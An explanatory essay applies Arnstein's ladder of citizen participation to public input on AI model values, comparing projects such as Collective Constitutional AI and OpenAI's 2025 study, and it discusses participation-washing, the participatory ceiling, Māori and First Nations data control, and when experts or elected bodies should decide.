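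## Judging whether participation gave people influence

A developer can survey thousands of people, publish the results and still build the model it had already planned. City planners met this problem long before language models existed. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including one on which she had advised the federal government. She defined participation as a transfer of power to people who have little of it, and sorted it into eight rungs. The examples on the right are invented:

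| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it could mean for the public-services assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | No participation | The ministry appoints a residents' committee to praise the finished assistant |
| 2. Therapy | No participation | Users who complain about an answer get a course on writing better prompts |
| 3. Informing | Token | The ministry publishes its default on family duty |
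| 4. Consultation | Token | The ministry asks residents which answer they prefer, then decides |
| 5. Placation | Token | Two residents sit on a board that advises the ministry |
| 6. Partnership | Power | Residents and the ministry must agree before the default changes |
| 7. Delegated power | Power | Residents hold most seats on the board that sets the default |
| 8. Citizen control | Power | A community runs its own assistant and negotiates what outsiders may change |

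On the first five rungs of Arnstein's ladder, officials can listen to people and then do as they like. Arnstein still thought that informing and consulting people could be useful first steps. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In New Haven, officials asked a hostile meeting to vote on the parts of a finished plan, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, and the officials learned nothing from the vote.

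### Five questions for any project

Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and said that real programmes might need 150 rungs. It is easier to apply as a set of questions:

1. Whom did the organisers invite?
2. What could participants change? A vote on principles matters less if the developer has already fixed the model's purpose, data and launch date.
3. Who made the final decision?
4. Did the organisers publish their reasons for refusing proposals? Without reasons, nobody can tell a safety concern from a commercial one.
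5. Can participants come back to check what the organisers made of their views, and have a say when the model changes?

Here are the answers for four projects, going by what their organisers have published:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Swiss AI Charter | OpenAI's 2025 study | LKValues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,002 US adults who had already heard of generative AI | 163 Swiss residents | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Sri Lankan volunteers online, of whom 205 took part |
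| Could change | The principles in an experimental model's charter | Nothing directly; they rated and ranked finished articles | OpenAI's rules, indirectly, by ranking answers and giving reasons | Which of 51 candidate values counted as Sri Lankan |
| Final decision | Votes set the ranking; researchers screened statements, chose the cut-off and edited the text | The developers | OpenAI's internal review | The researchers, using a 50% rule |
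| Reasons for refusals | Published, with examples and the voting data | Respondents had no way to make proposals | Published for the two main areas of refusal | Published as each value's level of support |
| Coming back | No second round reported | The developers planned a wider revision | 685 people returned to rank new answers, but not to check the proposed rules | No second round reported |

By Arnstein's standard, the last three are consultations. The Swiss survey is somewhat like the New Haven meeting, since few people would vote against "preventing harm". Collective Constitutional AI gave participants the most power because their votes largely determined the charter. But that charter governed an experimental model, and Anthropic took only one new principle from it for Claude.

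A project can publish its reasons without having dealt with the hard questions. Huang and colleagues explained, for example, that they removed a request for the AI to keep up with current events because a charter can't make a model do that. Their consensus rule had a larger effect. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule excluded the question of whether the model should put individual or collective good first, which is very close to what the daughter needs to know about her widowed father.

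In OpenAI's study, the public had less influence over more important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a proposal about a rule that ranks higher in its order of authority. It also concedes that a process with many automated steps may lack legitimacy because those steps are hard to interpret.

### Decoration and unpaid work

Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation involves the public mainly to look good. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues distinguished three kinds of participation. People may do work for a system, for example when a developer trains on their data without consent or payment. A developer may consult them once, as in a focus group. Or they may have a lasting relationship with the developer and help decide whether to build the system at all. The researchers count only the last kind as justice, but a company can advertise any of the three as participation.

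Birhane and colleagues added in 2022 that a project should be judged partly by how long it lasts and what participants get in return. One-off surveys do badly by both measures.

A consultation can be genuine even if the organiser keeps the final say. OpenAI, for example, clarified its rule on political content after its study. Nor is a survey misleading if the organiser presents it only as a survey. Huang and colleagues were careful not to present their charter as the will of the American public. The charge of sham consultation applies best to organisers who claim public authority for decisions they made themselves.

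The complaint about unpaid work is also old. Arnstein quotes a woman tired of surveys, who said nothing ever came of them except that "the surveyor gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done that day". Paying people addresses this complaint, and many of the projects that collect cultural data do so, but it doesn't give people influence. Suresh and colleagues point out that the workers who compare answers for preference training are usually paid but can only choose between outputs, according to goals the developer has set.

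### Too far from any one use

A more fundamental criticism is that people can't do much to shape a general-purpose model, however well the developer treats them. Suresh and colleagues reviewed efforts to involve outsiders in such models, from preference training and public charters to red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They placed these efforts on a four-step scale by Delgado and colleagues, which runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Almost all of them reached only the first two steps. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two reasons for it.

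The first problem is that a handful of companies own and control the leading models. They answer to shareholders and have little legal reason to share decisions with the people their models affect. Inviting an advocacy group to take part also exposes a company to public criticism. Making a model open doesn't remove the problem, since few institutions can afford to train or run one.

The second problem is that people are asked about values in the abstract, apart from any actual use. A teacher can say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions", but her answer draws on little of what she knows. If she were asked about a tutoring program for her own classroom, she could name the pupils it would confuse.

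Suresh and colleagues therefore propose adding two layers above the general-purpose model, which they call the foundation:

- The **subfloor** serves a sector such as health care or journalism. It holds shared data, tests, rules and ways to complain, and a non-profit, union or local government could own it.
- The **surface** is a particular service, such as one hospital's software. The people who will use it help decide what it does and whether to have it at all.

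One example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups from different communities would pool recordings of their accents and dialects, and name the risks to test for, such as errors that affect Black mothers. Each hospital could use the resulting speech model and tests without having to build its own, and its patients and staff could still reject the software.

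For the daughter's question, charities, carers and both language communities could run a subfloor for older people's care. They would write test questions about widowed parents and grade the answers, and every town with an assistant could use the results. The Indian health benchmark Samiksha is already partly similar, since civil-society organisations chose its topics and criteria.

The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. Their case studies are hypothetical. A model adapted for one sector inherits the biases of the model underneath, and it's unclear who is responsible when that causes harm. A subfloor for something as broad as the English language would concentrate power again. They say less about people who use a general model directly. A daughter who asks ChatGPT never uses the care sector's layer, so the general default still matters. Participation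 in shaping that default is limited, but it can still have influence. Changing the charter changed how Anthropic's experimental model behaved, even though the participants had no particular use in mind.

### Evidence that participation makes a difference

Collective Constitutional AI is the cleanest test of whether public input changes a model, because the two models it compared differed only in their charters. The model trained on the public's charter showed less social bias. This shows that the text of a charter matters, but a company could have written the same text without asking anyone. To credit participation itself, researchers would have to show that developers working alone tend to write worse charters.

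OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes that year's February update partly to outside feedback. This may well be right, but readers can't tell from the company's account what OpenAI would have changed without that feedback.

Evidence on trust is weaker still. In 2026, Mukamakuza and Kato, in *A Participatory Governance Framework for Culturally Adaptive LLM Personalization*, proposed a system in which communities keep their own data and local panels define acceptable answers. A governance board sets the weights in a score that decides whether an answer reaches the user:

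score = αD + βA + γI − δH

D stands for the diversity of viewpoints, A for fit with the community's culture, I for the share of references to minorities, and H for harm. Raising β, for instance, gives cultural fit more weight. Mukamakuza and Kato report that community satisfaction rose from 52% with an ordinary system to 87% with theirs, and that the score correlated with trust at 0.71.

These figures come from simulations, although 90 people took part in the evaluation. ChatGPT generated the chart that includes trust, and the caption labels the results hypothetical. Mukamakuza and Kato list real deployment as future work. Their paper offers a useful design for sharing control, but it provides no evidence that doing so makes real users trust a model more.

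A better experiment would separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing who wrote the rules. Researchers could show one group answers based on a publicly written charter and a company's charter without saying which is which, and show a second group the same answers with their true sources. If only the second group preferred the public version, participation would have improved the model's reputation but not its answers.

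### Communities that keep control

At the top of the ladder, a community starts the work itself, without an invitation from a developer. Birhane and colleagues studied two of the best-known examples, both of which began with languages that large companies served badly.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people produced some 310 hours of recordings in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that turns spoken Māori into text.

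The broadcaster keeps the recordings and decides who may use them. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, requires users to respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori people. This rules out releasing the data to everyone, although an open release would probably have produced more tools sooner. The licence also can't control recordings that others find elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in those ten days.

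Masakhane, the African research network, controls its research agenda and much of the data its members create. In 2020, its members published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and people without formal training in the field contributed to the research. But such work builds on open models like Llama and DeepSeek, according to Communications of the ACM, so the network doesn't control the defaults it starts from. Masakhane is also small for the task, with roughly one participant for every two of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Community projects can also split over who should govern a model and what it should contain.

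First Nations in Canada have concentrated on rules for data. Their **OCAP** principles, which date from 1998, are ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, controls how researchers collect and use it, can see it wherever it is held, and can hold it itself. First Nations organisations have used the principles to run their own national health survey. The rules slow data collection and limit its scale, because Canada has more than 600 First Nations and a developer who wants data from all of them may need a great many agreements.

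Possession is particularly hard to reconcile with training because developers can't easily remove what a model has learned from a file, even if the file itself can be returned. Suresh and colleagues mention a design called SILO that avoids part of this problem by keeping sensitive texts in a separate store. The model draws on the store only when answering, so the texts' owners can withdraw them later.

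Mukherjee and Mathew want to extend OCAP from data to a model's judgments by having communities write charters and test whether models follow them. They accept that this would delay developers' launches in some markets. It would also need steady funding. Arnstein warned that people can win control of a programme and then find that it has no money.

### When experts or elected bodies should decide

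More public control isn't always better, because participants may not know enough to choose well. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. They might have preferred free health insurance if anyone had told them it was possible. OpenAI's participants didn't have to consider children's safety or emotional dependence when they judged whether a model should write erotica.

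*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a process that involves the public and experts at different stages. Organisers first teach people about AI and collect their ideas. A smaller group then drafts the charter in private, so that it can make compromises, and the public votes on the result. This would give people a veto, which the Swiss respondents lacked, but would leave the wording to the drafters.

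Participants can also be few and unrepresentative. A 1968 government review of the neighbourhood programmes found that the residents who took part were mostly upwardly mobile workers, so their consent was weak evidence of what young or unemployed residents thought. A well-organised group can also fill an open meeting with its supporters, as a religious association or a care-home lobby could easily do on the daughter's question. Recruiting a random sample makes this harder, but the people chosen are accountable to nobody afterwards, whereas members of a community organisation can at least replace its leaders.

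Elected bodies have the strongest rival claim to represent a community. Daniel Moynihan, a sociologist and later senator, argued that city councils already did so. Adam Walinsky replied by citing Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor area of New York with 450,000 people. It had one high school and received no urban renewal money in the programme's first years, because its needs were overlooked among those of the city's eight million residents. A national parliament can overlook a small language community in the same way.

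The choice doesn't have to be the same for every part of an answer. Doctors should settle whether a treatment works, and a parliament has a good claim to decide what the assistant costs and which benefits it explains. Neither has special authority on what a daughter owes her father. For that default, the ministry could copy the partnership that residents of Philadelphia negotiated in the 1960s. They held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and officials couldn't send a plan to the city council until residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The residents also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own planners. A community board without such a budget would have to rely on the ministry's engineers to explain what the model can do.
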